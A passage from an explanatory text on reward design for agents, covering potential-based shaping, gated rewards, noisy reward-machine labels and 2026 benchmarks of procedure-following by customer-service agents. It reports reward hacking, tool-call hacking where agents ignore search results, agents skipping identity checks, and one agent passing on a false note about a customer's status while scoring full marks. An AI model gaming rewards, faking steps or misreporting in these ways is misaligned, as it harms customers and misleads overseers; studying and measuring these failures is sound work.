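The potential of the last state is easy to get wrong. It seems natural to give the finished task the highest potential of all, but then the agent keeps that amount when the episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states that the agent can reach from the same starting point:

| Final state | Task reward | Potential | Total at γ = 0.9, if the potential is kept | Total, if the final potential is zero |
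|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 0 | 1,000 | 900 | 0 |
| g₂ | 100 | 10 | 109 | 100 |

With the potentials as given, the agent prefers the worthless state g₁. This mistake occurs for any γ above about 0.1.

Grześ had earlier proposed removing the shaping reward from the last move. That only shifts the problem back one move, because the agent then keeps the potential of the second-to-last state. The correct solution is to leave the reward in place and set the potential of the last state to zero.

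The same rule applies when an episode stops because time has run out. If the coffee robot fetches a cup and time runs out on its next move, the reward for that move must be 0 − 3 = −3, which cancels the reward for fetching the cup. If the designer omits this penalty, the robot finishes with a return of 2.43 despite delivering nothing. The same state keeps its ordinary potential when an episode continues past it.

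MiRA, the web-agent method that rewards changes in a progress score, uses a similar difference but without γ. If there is no discounting, the rewards still add up to the final score minus the initial score. But unless the program resets the score to zero at the end, an attempt that stops halfway keeps the reward for its progress, and this can change which policy is best.

### What shaping does not guarantee

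Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, even if that reward is wrong. In the boat race, suppose the designer keeps the arrow rewards and adds shaping based on the boat's position. A lap and an on-and-off loop both return the boat to where it started, so without discounting, the shaping rewards add up to zero for both, and the lap and the loop remain tied.

Leike and colleagues note that one way to understand the boat-race problem is that the reward is not potential-based. But replacing the arrow rewards with rewards based on a potential over the eight tiles wouldn't teach the boat to sail laps either, because a full lap would earn only the penalties for moving. The penalty for backing off avoids this because the rewards then follow a total that keeps rising from lap to lap. Each new arrow tile adds 3 and each tile the boat backs off subtracts 3. The total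 can't be worked out from the boat's position alone, but its change can be worked out from each move.

Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that if a designer adds payments that are not potential-based, there are environments in which the best policy changes for the worse. Such payments can still work in a particular task if the designer knows enough about the possible moves to rule out a loop.

Shaping doesn't guarantee faster learning, either. Wiewiora (2011) proves that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as changing the initial estimates. For example, a Q-learner without shaping rewards makes the same updates as one with them if it starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates for each state s. If the potential equals the true value of each state, the agent has little left to learn, but if the potential is higher towards a dead end, the agent has to unlearn those initial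 estimates.

This advice doesn't help with some training methods. In its simplest form, GRPO adds up the rewards of each attempt and compares the totals. Without discounting, shaping changes every total in the group by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the advantages don't change. Shaping helps only if the algorithm also assigns credit to individual moves.

The theorem is about which policy is best, but an agent with limited training may never find that policy. Robotics engineers have often done without the guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), most successful applications used simpler payments that can change the best policy, and most studies that found faster learning with potentials used grid worlds or other small systems.

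### Paying for steps only if the task succeeds

Another way to stop an agent from exploiting rewards for single steps is to withhold them until the end and give them only if the whole task has succeeded. This condition is called a gate.

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, use a gate to train a language model that judges which of two long answers to a question is better. Before it decides, the judge can search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature. Its reward is

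R = R_EM + sign(R_EM) · λ · R_tool

R_EM is 1 if the judge picks the right answer and 0 otherwise. R_tool is 1 if it picks suitable search tools and 0 if it picks unsuitable ones, and λ is 0.5. The sign function is 1 if R_EM is positive and 0 otherwise, so the judge gets no reward for a wrong answer, even if it picked suitable tools.

| Judgment | Tools | With the gate | Without the gate | Result only |
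|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | suitable | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| right | unsuitable | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| wrong | suitable | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| wrong | unsuitable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hu and colleagues trained the judge with all three rewards. Without the gate, it searched far too much, both in training and in the later tests. They suggest that this was because it could earn reward for suitable searches even when its judgment was wrong. (They give the range of this reward as −0.5 to 1.5, so the version they tested seems to have penalized poor tool choices as well.)

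When the judge was rewarded only for the result, it instead wrote shorter responses, avoided the tools and answered directly, which noticeably lowered its performance. In principle, this reward also favours searching when searching improves the judgment. But a small model that can't yet use what it finds well probably gains little from searching at first, so it may stop searching before it learns to use the results.

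Suppose the judge always chooses suitable tools. Without the gate, raising its accuracy from 50% to 90% increases its average reward from 1.0 to 1.4. With the gate, the same improvement increases the average from 0.75 to 1.35. The gate therefore strengthens the incentive to be accurate and reduces the reward for careless searching, though a judge that searches and then guesses is still rewarded for its searches half the time.

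The size of the tool reward mattered less than the gate. When Hu and colleagues doubled λ, which sets that size, from 0.5 to 1, average accuracy rose from 86.9% to 89.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both figures are below the 91.3% in the paper's main results, so the comparison may have used a different training setup.

A gate is a poor choice for tasks that an agent almost never completes. With a gate, the untrained agent in the five-step task from the previous section would receive no milestone rewards until its first complete success. The judge in OpenReward avoids this problem because it picks one of two answers and is right about half the time even if it guesses. For harder tasks, the designer must choose between rewarding partial success, which risks loops, and waiting for complete success.

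A gate also doesn't stop an agent from padding a successful attempt with unnecessary steps. If finishing a task earns 1 and each search adds 0.1, an agent that is about to succeed can earn another 5 by running 50 extra searches. The designer still needs to limit the total reward for searches or reward each kind of step only once.

Unlike potential-based shaping, a gate can change which successful attempt gets the highest reward. In OpenReward, a correct judgment gets a higher reward if the judge used suitable tools, even when it could have answered from memory. This is useful if the designer wants judgments based on evidence. If searching is only a means to a correct answer, the gate encourages unnecessary searches, and shaping is the better choice.

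A bonus is too weak when a step is compulsory. A correct judgment without suitable tools still earns 1 out of a maximum of 1.5. If a surgeon must obtain consent, for example, the designer would make the whole reward depend on consent, so that a successful operation without it earns nothing.

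## Deciding whether a step has been done

A gate or a milestone reward works only if some program can tell a finished step from an unfinished one. In a reward machine, this is the job of the labelling function, which turns the observations after each action into events. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* writes it as

L : States × Actions × States → 2ᴾ

where P is the set of possible events and 2ᴾ is the set of all its subsets, because several events can happen in the same step. When the robot walks up to the coffee machine, the output is {coffee}. In an empty corridor, it is the empty set.

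In a small simulation, a designer can write the labelling function in a few lines, because the program tracks the position of every object. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, argue that writing it is a burden even there. Standard environments output only a state and a reward, so somebody has to write a labelling function for each environment. It must be general enough for every task that may be set there, but specific enough for the task at hand. Without a suitable label, a reward machine can't even express a Markov reward, such as a reward for reaching a particular cell. Outside simulations, the labelling function is usually a sensor or a trained classifier, and it makes mistakes.

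### How one wrong label spreads

With a Markov reward, a detection error affects only one reward. With a reward machine, the error can also leave the memory in the wrong state, which affects later rewards. If the detector misses the robot's visit to the coffee machine, the memory state stays at "no coffee", and the robot gets no reward for delivering the coffee. If the detector reports a visit that never happened, the robot can earn the full reward by going straight to the office.

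Suppose a detector recognises each completed step 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. A correct run of five steps then earns the reward with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and a correct run of ten steps with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To reward 95% of correct five-step runs, the detector would have to recognise each step about 99% of the time.

The chance of a wrong acceptance grows with the number of attempts. If the detector accepts 5% of failed tries, an agent that can try 20 times has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of passing without ever doing the step. With three tries, the chance is about 14%.

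Adding a second detector reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The figures in the table hold if both detectors have the error rates above, their errors are independent, and an honest agent tries each step once.

| Rule for accepting a step | Correct five-step runs rewarded | Undone step accepted within 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| one detector | 77% | 64% |
| both of two detectors must report it | 60% | 5% |
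| either of two detectors may report it | 99% | 87% |

In practice, errors are rarely independent. An image classifier usually gives the same answer to the same image, so an agent gains nothing by repeating an identical failed attempt. But once the agent finds a situation that the classifier wrongly marks as done, it can earn the reward every time it recreates that situation, and training makes it do so more often.

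Rare events cause a further problem, because many reports of them can be false even when the sensor is usually right. In an example from *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, coffee machines occupy 2 of 108 cells and a sensor gives the right reading 99% of the time. In 10,800 visits spread evenly over the grid, the robot enters a coffee cell 200 times, and the sensor reports coffee on 198 of them. It also reports coffee on 106 of the other 10,600 visits, so only about 65% of its coffee reports are correct.

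*RM-VLM* measures the damage from wrong labels in a grid world where an agent must visit six coloured shapes, first all the red ones, then the blue, then the green. The researchers flipped each correct label with a small probability, then trained an agent that treated the resulting labels as correct.

| Chance of flipping each label | Episodes with a wrong memory state | Episodes in which the agent succeeded |
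|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% | 84% |
| 2% | 46% | 55% |
| 5% | 75% | 16% |

The middle column is roughly what one would expect if each episode contained about 30 labels that could spoil the record.

### Noise is only one of the faults

If a kitchen rewards cooks for washing their hands, its check for handwashing can fail in three ways. A camera may miss a wash or detect one that didn't happen. The check may only require "hands under the tap for 20 seconds", which a cook can do without soap. Or it may only require that the tap is running, which is true even if somebody else left it on.

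A better camera fixes only the first fault. With the other two conditions, it would correctly detect that the hands were under the tap or that the water was running, so the designer has to change the conditions themselves.

### Calling a tool and ignoring the result

Language-model agents that research questions give a clear example of steps done only in form. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, studied agents that can search the web, read pages, query a document collection and look up facts in a knowledge graph. The usual training reward is

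R = λR_format + (1 − λ)R_answer

where R_format checks that the agent's output and tool calls are well formed, R_answer checks the final answer, and λ sets their relative weight. Neither part depends on whether the agent used what the tool returned. An agent can therefore call a search engine, ignore the results, answer from memory and earn the full reward.

Ma and colleagues call this tool-call hacking. The symptoms they describe are that the agent keeps calling the same one or two tools whatever the question, and that its reasoning stays the same when somebody changes the content of the search results. They exclude tools that run code or do arithmetic, where a wrong result or a failed run is usually visible. A search result influences an answer only through the agent's reasoning, so its influence is much easier to fake.

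Their remedy gives every search result an identification number. After each tool call, the agent must say whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite the ones it is using. Training then combines three rewards:

- A citation earns +1 if it has the right form, agrees with the agent's verdict and refers to results that exist. Otherwise it earns −1.
- At one randomly chosen step, the program changes the evidence. If the agent had called the results helpful, the program replaces the cited text with text on an unrelated topic, and the agent earns the drop in its probability of saying "helpful". A drop from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7, while no drop earns nothing. If the agent had called the results unhelpful, the program inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise in the same probability.
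- A language model scores how well the cited evidence supports the final answer. As the agent improves, this score gradually gives way to a score for correctness.

The agent trained this way answered 67.2% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining several facts, and 78.0% on a similar test, 2WikiMultihopQA. An agent with the same tools but only the usual reward scored 61.7% and 67.4%. When the researchers added an irrelevant tool to a biomedical test, their agent's score fell from 45.6% to 43.9%, while an agent with the usual reward fell from 38.9% to 31.8%.

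Accuracy is indirect evidence that an agent uses its sources. The new agent was also first trained on demonstrations by GPT-5. These can't explain the whole gain, because a model trained only on the demonstrations scored 45.5% on HotpotQA.

An agent can still earn some of the rewards by only appearing to do a step. The citation check tests only form, because it accepts any existing number. The changed-evidence test measures the agent's verdict on the results, not its answer, so an agent could judge relevance well and still answer from memory. The inserted passages may be false, so the agent learns to respond to text that looks relevant, whether or not it is accurate.

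The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes such agent failures to rewards that depend only on the final result, and recommends checking individual tool calls. This helps only if the check covers what the agent did with each call's output. The usual reward already checks each call's format, and the tool reward in OpenReward, described in the previous section, depends on which tool the judge picked.

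### Conditions that are already true

Some conditions come true without any action by the agent. *RM-VLM* uses a language model to write reward machines and instructs it to assume that no sub-goal has been met at the start. If a sub-goal has already been met, the reward machine skips that step. Skipping makes sense for a robot that should leave a drawer open, because the designer cares only that the drawer is open. But it would be a mistake for a clerk who must check an account number before each payment, if the condition were "the account is marked as checked" and the mark was from last year.

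The designer can often avoid this by defining the step as a change. For example, the condition "the account was unmarked before this action and is marked after it" can't be true at the start. One of the worlds in *RM-VLM* uses such events. The agent walks around a room picking up boxes and balls, and a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, has to find the frame in which each object disappears. The question includes the requirement that the camera has not moved, because a box also goes out of view when the agent turns away.

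In another of its environments, a robot arm handles a cube and a drawer, and the description given to the model says that the cube is inside the drawer if it isn't visible. The resulting label was 99.3% accurate on recorded behaviour. On a real table, though, a robot rewarded under this rule could satisfy it by pushing the cube behind something.

### Guards that read the state directly

Krug and Neider remove the labelling function altogether. In their symbolic reward machines, each transition has a guard, which is a formula about the state itself. Instead of waiting for the label "office", the machine might test whether

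4 ≤ x < 6 and 2 ≤ y < 4

where x and y are the robot's coordinates. Exactly one next memory state must be possible for every input, so guards that lead to different memory states must never be true together, and some guard must always be true.

In Krug and Neider's main example, a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching one office, then 2 for reaching another and 10 for returning to where it started. One algorithm, QSRM, learns this task from a symbolic machine that the designer supplies. Like the method of Toro Icarte and colleagues, it shares experience between memory states. Krug and Neider prove that it converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions.

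A second algorithm, LSRM, also learns the machine, starting with a single memory state. It compares the rewards its machine predicts with the environment's actual rewards. Whenever they differ, it adds the history to a list of counterexamples and looks for a new machine that fits them all. The designer supplies either the possible guards or templates whose numbers the program fills in. In tests on discrete and continuous worlds, the symbolic methods did as well as existing reward-machine methods and better than the standard baselines.

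This approach suits states made up of a few meaningful numbers, such as a position or a temperature. It would be hard to write a formula over millions of pixel values for "the cook has washed both hands". LSRM also learns from rewards that the environment already gives, so something must already be detecting the right sequence. If those rewards are wrong, the learned machine will reproduce the mistake, although the designer can read its formulas and may notice.

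*Neural Reward Machines* deals with images by training a neural network to supply the labels. The designer provides the task's reward machine but doesn't specify what any event looks like, so the network has to find labels that account for the rewards. Several sets of labels may fit the rewards equally well. In the paper's example, an agent must visit a pickaxe, a lava cell and a door in any order. If the network swaps the labels for the lava and the door, every history still earns the same reward, so the mistake can't be detected from this task's data. The paper calls such solutions reasoning shortcuts and gives an algorithm for finding the ones that no data can rule out.

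Swapping the two labels does no harm until somebody reuses them for a task such as "reach the door and avoid the lava". Some of these mistakes can be detected when the sub-tasks have a required order. If the agent had to visit the lava before the door, the swapped labels would predict rewards for the wrong histories.

### Keeping several possibilities open

If the labels are noisy, a program can keep a probability for each memory state instead of settling on one, as Prob-IRM does in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. After the coffee report that is correct 65% of the time, Prob-IRM gives "has coffee" a probability of 0.65 and "no coffee yet" a probability of 0.35. The agent's policy takes these probabilities as input, so it can learn to act differently when the memory state is uncertain.

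Prob-IRM also learns the reward machine from noisy histories. It draws ten possible versions of each history, including or leaving out each event according to its probability. A logic program then searches for a simple machine that fits most versions, and can ignore rare versions that are probably sensor errors.

The researchers tested the method in an office grid at sensor confidences of 100%, 90% and 80%. Only the sensors for the first items on each task's list were noisy. The agents learned to deliver coffee, with or without mail, at every confidence level. They also learned to visit four places in order at 90%, but did less well at 80%, mainly because of one difficult run. A comparison method that assumed the sensor readings were correct learned the four-place task only without noise.

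"Confidence" here means the probability that an event happened, given that the sensor reported it. The sensors are more accurate than this number suggests. If coffee machines fill 2 of 108 cells, a sensor must give the right reading about 99.5% of the time to reach 80% confidence. Even so, at 80% confidence, performance was high for up to three places, began to fall at four and dropped drastically at five. The method needs records of successful attempts without any sensor error to learn the right machine, and these become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer.

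Keeping probabilities can also credit an agent for doing nothing. Suppose the robot stands still after the first coffee report and receives the same reading twice more. The program counts each reading as new evidence, so the probability of "has coffee" rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96. The researchers found little practical effect in their experiments, but these were not designed to provoke the problem.

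Prob-IRM can handle noisy reports of individual steps, but it also assumes that the agent always learns for certain when an attempt has ended and whether it succeeded. The paper suggests that a human supervisor could decide this. To check that the steps of an ordered task happened in the right order, the supervisor would need to watch the whole attempt or have a reliable record of it.

### Machines and labels from language models

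*RM-VLM* uses a language model to turn a description of the task into a list of events and a reward machine. It then uses a vision-language model to judge from images which events have happened. The open model Gemma-4-31B serves as both.

Recognising single events is much easier for such a model than judging an ordered task as a whole. In the grid world with six shapes, agents succeeded in 98% of episodes when the model labelled single events and a reward machine tracked the order, but they never succeeded when the model had to decide from the full instruction whether the task was complete.

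Like Prob-IRM, the method keeps probabilities for the memory states, but it also uses facts about the world. In the grid, for example, every object has both a colour and a shape. If the model outputs "red" but no shape, the output is probably wrong, and in the paper's worked example the probability that the agent is still at the start remains about 94%. If the model outputs both "red" and "circle", the probability that the agent has reached a red object rises to about 84%.

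These facts matter more than the probabilities. The table shows the robot arm's success rates when the program treats labels as correct, when it keeps probabilities without the extra facts, and when it uses both. The last column shows success rates with perfect labels.

| Task | Face value | Probabilities only | Probabilities and facts | Perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open the drawer and window | 59% | 49% | 98% | 98% |
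| close and lock both | 16% | 13% | 53% | 97% |
| put the cube in the drawer | 84% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 53% | 44% | 73% | 72% |

Using probabilities alone never worked better here than taking the labels at face value. Most of the improvement came from adding facts such as "a locked drawer can't open", partly because the reward machine then had to register that the drawer was unlocked before it could accept that it was open. Closing and locking the drawer remained difficult, although a different learning algorithm reached 92% with the same labels.

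To calculate the probabilities, the program needs the detector's error rate. In the grid world with 5% of labels flipped, setting this rate to half its true value did no harm, but setting it to twice the true value reduced success from 52% to zero.

### How often the models were wrong

The researchers generated ten machines for each of twelve tasks and compared them with machines written by experts. They also compared the labels with the true state of each simulation.

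| What the model produced | Share wrong | What exposes the error |
|---|---|---|
| machine built from separate sub-tasks, with generated events | 6 of 120 | a check that the machine is well formed |
| machine written in one piece, with the experts' events | 33 of 120 | comparison with an expert's machine |
| labels in the grid world | 0.4% | the true state |
| "the drawer is open" | 25% | the true state |
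| "the window is fully open" | 41% | the true state |

The six faulty machines in the first row were malformed, for instance because two transitions could apply at once, and a simple program could catch that. In the second row, the model got the machine wrong in all ten runs on three tasks that allow several orders. These failures are more worrying because a well-formed machine that rejects a valid order would run without an error message, and the designer would see only an agent that seemed slow to learn.

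Read as a plain yes or no, the model's label for whether the window was fully open was wrong for 41% of the images. Always answering "no" would have been wrong for only 36%, the share of images in which the window was fully open. The agents still opened the drawer and window in 98% of episodes because the method allowed for the label's known error rates.

The training experiments used the experts' machines and events, not the generated ones. The success rates therefore measure how well agents learn from imperfect labels, and don't test the whole process from a written instruction to a trained agent.

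A designer who relies on these tools in a new setting will have neither an expert's machine nor a simulator's true state. Labelling a few hundred images by hand would be enough to reveal an error rate like the window's. But error rates measured on recorded behaviour may not hold after training, because a trained agent spends more time wherever the detector rewards it. The designer would need to check the labels again on the trained agent's own attempts.

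## Software agents that must follow a procedure

The steps of a software agent are often easier to detect than those of a robot. A bank's agent, for example, acts by calling tools, which are programs that look up an account or file a form. The bank's system can log every call in order, so it can detect without a camera whether the agent checked a caller's identity before changing an address. But the best-known tests of such agents mainly measure the result and use little of the log.

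### Scoring by the final database

In one of these tests, tau-bench (2024), a language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop. The agent receives a written policy on matters such as refunds, and handles the customer's request by sending messages and calling tools. After the conversation, the benchmark compares the final database with the one a correct solution would produce. In a newer version, tau2-bench, an agent earns 1 if both the database and what it told the customer match the expected result, and 0 otherwise, according to *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026).

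This outcome check can't detect a missing step that leaves the database unchanged. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that tau-bench's creators acknowledged this limitation. For example, an agent could process a return without asking the customer to confirm it and still get full marks.

Yu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bank dispute. Some banks require a customer who reports a payment error by phone to confirm the report in writing. Under Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments, such a bank must tell the customer this during the call and give the address for the letter. Suppose two agents file the same dispute over an unauthorised payment, but only one gives this notice, so the other's customer doesn't know that she has to write or where to send the letter. The bank's records are identical after both runs, so an outcome check accepts both.

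The notice therefore needs its own check. In CXBench, a benchmark built by Yu and colleagues, the agent must give the notice before asking the customer to approve the draft dispute. The regulation doesn't mention drafts. Yu and colleagues chose this point because the log records when the agent asks for approval.

### Three measurements from 2026

CXBench has 120 tasks from banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. Seven language models attempted each task once, with another model playing the customer. One check tests the final records, and another tests the process. In the process check, a program tests hard rules, such as the order of tool calls, and a language model judges requirements that depend on wording, such as a ban on misleading promises.

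Of the 840 runs, 582 (69.3%) had the right outcome, but only 116 (13.8%) also passed the process check, so four out of five runs with the right outcome broke at least one rule. The gap was widest in banking, where 94.3% of runs had the right outcome and 5.7% passed both checks.

A run fails the process check if it breaks any applicable rule, however minor, so the low figure partly reflects the number of rules. If ten independent rules applied to each task, an agent that kept each one 85% of the time would keep all ten in about 20% of runs, which is close to the share of runs with a correct outcome that passed the check here.

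Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested three models on tau-bench, with four attempts at each airline and shop task. GPT-5 read each conversation together with the policy and judged whether the agent had followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data correctly, done what it claimed, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. The table shows how many attempts succeeded by tau-bench's own score, and in how many of those GPT-5 found no violation.

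| Agent | Shop: all successes | Shop: no violation | Airline: all successes | Airline: no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes contained a violation, depending on the model and the type of task. On the shop tasks, Mistral ranked above Kimi by tau-bench's score but below Kimi after the correction. GPT-5 completed 58% of the shop tasks in all four attempts, but only 24% in all four without a violation.

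Sharma and colleagues built AgentPex, a program that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and judge whether the agent followed them. They applied it to 424 tau2-bench conversations from three older models. AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of the 58 conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score.

### Which violations concern order

These percentages combine serious failures with trivial ones, and many have nothing to do with order. The table gives some examples. The counts come from different sets of runs, so they can't be compared.

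| Violation | Study | Count | About order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| changing an account without first checking the customer's identity | Sharma and colleagues | 7 instances, all by o4-mini | yes |
| checking an insurance reporter's authority without first reading the policy summary | Yu and colleagues | 47 of 466 runs with only the outcome right | yes |
| writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message | Sharma and colleagues | 449 instances by Claude | only as a matter of format |
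| doing a sum without the required calculator | Sharma and colleagues | 11 instances | no |
| misstating the company's policy | Cao and colleagues | 22 of 36 flagged airline successes by Kimi | no |
| reporting wrong prices or flight details | Cao and colleagues | 27 of 63 flagged airline successes by Mistral | no |

The most common violation in the AgentPex study, writing to the customer and calling a tool at the same time, is also one of the least important. The airline's instructions forbid it, but it rarely affects anyone. Sharma and colleagues report 449 such instances among 723 violations, in 128 of Claude's 140 conversations. If all 128 conversations contain this violation, it must occur in at least 46 of the 58 with perfect scores, because at most 12 conversations are free of it. The figure of 48 would then be weak evidence of skipped steps.

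The violations can be mild, as in one conversation with a perfect score. A customer suspected that she had booked several flights for the same day, and the agent found the conflicts and cancelled two reservations at her request. AgentPex marked the agent down for remarking that her itinerary now made more sense, for combining text with tool calls, and for not looking up the reservations again afterwards. Looking them up again is sensible, but that step came from a plan the language model had predicted, not from the airline's policy.

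Skipping an identity check is much more serious, because the agent may give a stranger control of an account, but it occurred only seven times.

Cao and colleagues count a missing check as a failure to follow policy, the same category they use for actions the policy always forbids. They don't separately count steps done in the wrong order. In their most worrying example, a customer claimed to be a Gold member, and GPT-5 looked up her record, which listed her as a regular member. It then passed her to a human colleague with a note that falsely described her as a Gold member. The agent got full marks because the database was unchanged, as the test required.

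In CXBench, a program tests the hard rules, which makes the types of failure easier to separate. Among the 466 runs that reached the right outcome through a faulty process, 38 broke only hard rules, 329 failed only the model's judgment, and 99 failed on both counts. At most 137 of these runs (29%) broke a rule about order that the program could check. The number is probably lower, because the hard rules also cover permissions and the contents of forms. But some of the model's findings also concern order.

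An insurance claim from the benchmark includes both kinds. The agent drafted a request for a total-loss review, gave the customer the required notices, corrected the draft and then had the corrected version submitted. It broke a hard rule by never checking whether the person reporting the loss was authorized to do so. The judge also objected that the notices belonged to the old draft, which raises the question of how long a step's effect must last.

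### How far the judges can be trusted

Yu and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5.6-sol, with one software-engineering expert on 120 runs by a single model. The two agreed on 106 runs (88%). The expert confirmed 83 of the 87 failures the judge reported, but also found failures in 10 of the 33 runs the judge passed. The judge was therefore too lenient overall on these runs, so its errors don't explain the low pass rate. But the researchers had used the same 120 runs to refine the judge, so agreement may be lower on other runs. No lawyer independently checked how they turned the regulations into rules.

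Replacing the judge with another model on 720 of the runs changed the share that passed both checks only slightly, from 13.9% to 14.7%. This shows that the two models apply the checklist in similar ways, but they could both be wrong.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that their judge had flagged for violations and confirmed about 94–95% of them. They didn't check the successes it had cleared, so the number of missed violations is unknown. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three agents, and it had the best results of the three. For AgentPex, people reviewed only 15 of the judge's decisions, including 13 reported violations, and found no false alarms.

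*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested judges on runs with known faults. A script correctly handled 100 requests at a simulated support desk, and a program then made 300 faulty versions by changing one step at a time. In one type of fault, the agent issued a refund without checking that the customer was eligible, but its reply to the customer was identical to the one in the correct run.

A 14-billion-parameter model given only the request and the reply did not distinguish runs with faults that left the reply unchanged from correct runs. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but flagged the matching correct runs just as often. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it caught all 200 of these faults and raised no false alarms in the 100 correct runs.

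The judge did much worse on wording. When the program added an invented promise to the reply, the judge flagged it only 9 times out of 50, and 8 of those involved the same sentence about a voucher. It often went through the steps, found them in order and accepted the promise. A bank should therefore not assume that one judge can check both the order of steps and the content of notices.

### Rules over tool calls

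*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) checks the order of steps with formulas instead of model judges. The formulas apply to the list of tool calls, where each entry contains the tool's name, arguments, result and position. The language includes the future operators of temporal logic for finite histories, so a rule can require every search to eventually lead to a citation. It also has ready-made conditions, such as "tool X before tool Y" or "tool X exactly three times".

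In AgentLTL, the condition "X before Y" compares only the first use of X with the first use of Y. If a customer reports two errors in one call, an agent that gives the written-confirmation notice once and then files both disputes satisfies the condition, even if each dispute needed its own notice. To prevent this, the designer has to use another condition that compares particular uses, such as the second notice with the second filing.

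Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is

C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all the rules)

Elkoussy and Perez use six types of rule:

| What the rule covers | Weight |
|---|---|
| the order of the whole sequence | 4 |
| the order of two particular calls | 3 |
| the number of calls to a tool | 3 |
| the choice between two branches | 2 |
| arguments given in the task | 1.5 |
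| exact arguments, including calculated ones | 1 |

Suppose a procedure has one rule of each type, with a total weight of 14.5. An agent that gives the notice too late breaks both rules about order and scores 1 − 7/14.5, or 0.52. An agent that leaves out the notice also breaks the rule about the number of calls and scores 0.31.

Real procedures have more rules, so each rule has less effect on the score. In the paper's worked example, the weights add up to 46.5, and an agent that breaks one rule of weight 4 still scores 0.91. A weighted sum is useful for measuring progress, but compulsory steps, such as giving a required notice or obtaining a patient's consent, need a gate that withholds the reward if the agent skips them.

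Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve kinds of procedure, with 360 runs per model. The tools had names such as tool_a and did simple arithmetic. In one procedure, the agent gets a list of numbers, sends the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another, and adds up the results with a third.

| Model | Correct answers | Whole-sequence rules kept | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
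| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 62.2% | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 15.3% | 0.74 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 45.0% | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6% | 11.9% | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8% | 29.2% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 68.6% | 0.87 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 32.5% | 11.1% | 0.62 |

Every model did worse on the whole-sequence rules than on any other type of rule. The models usually chose the right tools and arguments but called the tools in the wrong order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of its runs but followed only 15% of the whole-sequence rules. Qwen3-Next-80B followed the most whole-sequence rules but answered fewer than half of the tasks correctly.

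In these tasks, much of the required order has no effect on the result. The tools keep no memory between calls, so an agent can make independent calls in either order. According to Elkoussy and Perez, one common shortcut is to make several calls at once that should be made one at a time. This is harmless in arithmetic, but a bank's agent that requests an identity check and changes the address at the same time has made the change before knowing the result of the check. The low scores are therefore evidence that models often ignore a prescribed order when they can get the answer without it, but they don't measure how often models would do so when the order matters to a customer.

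The language can also require that every name or number in the final answer appear in the result of some tool call. Elkoussy and Perez tested this with 160 questions about where to find functions in public software projects. Under the default instructions, the two larger models answered about half of the questions correctly, but the tool results did not fully support any of those correct answers. A stricter instruction raised the share of answers that met the rule, but most of the additional ones were refusals, which meet it because they contain no names or numbers.

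### Training on the compliance score

Because the compliance score gives partial credit, it can serve as a training reward in much the same way as milestones do. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with GRPO on 300 short tasks. The reward was

R = 0.5 C + 0.25 A + 0.25 D

where C is the compliance score, A depends on whether the answer is correct, and D measures how similar the agent's tool calls are to those of a model solution. D is 1 for an identical list and falls with each difference. One call with the wrong arguments, for example, lowers it to about 0.61.

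| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| correct answers, full test | 13.4% | 57.2% |
| compliance score, full test | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| average number of tool calls, full test | 50.5 | 9.1 |
| correct answers, two procedures left out of training | 7.7% | 46.2% |
| correct answers, unfamiliar tool names | 23.1% | 61.5% |

The model improved on procedures and tool names it had not seen in training, which suggests that it learned more than a few fixed lists of calls. But before training, it often repeated calls without making progress, which also repeatedly broke rules about order. Training largely stopped this, which explains part of the improvement on the full test.

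The main results compare the trained model only with the untrained one, so they don't show how much the rules contributed. Half of the reward came from correct answers and similarity to the reference solution, and a model trained on correct answers alone might also have stopped looping and improved its accuracy. Another problem is that the similarity term favours the route in the reference solution even when the rules allow others.

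The tests also don't show whether the method would work outside arithmetic, in tasks where tools fail and customers change their minds. Elkoussy and Perez trained only one model, and it never solved the procedure that combined nested loops with branches. On real tasks, experts would have to write the rules by hand, since there would be no program to derive them from a known solution.

### Making the wrong order impossible

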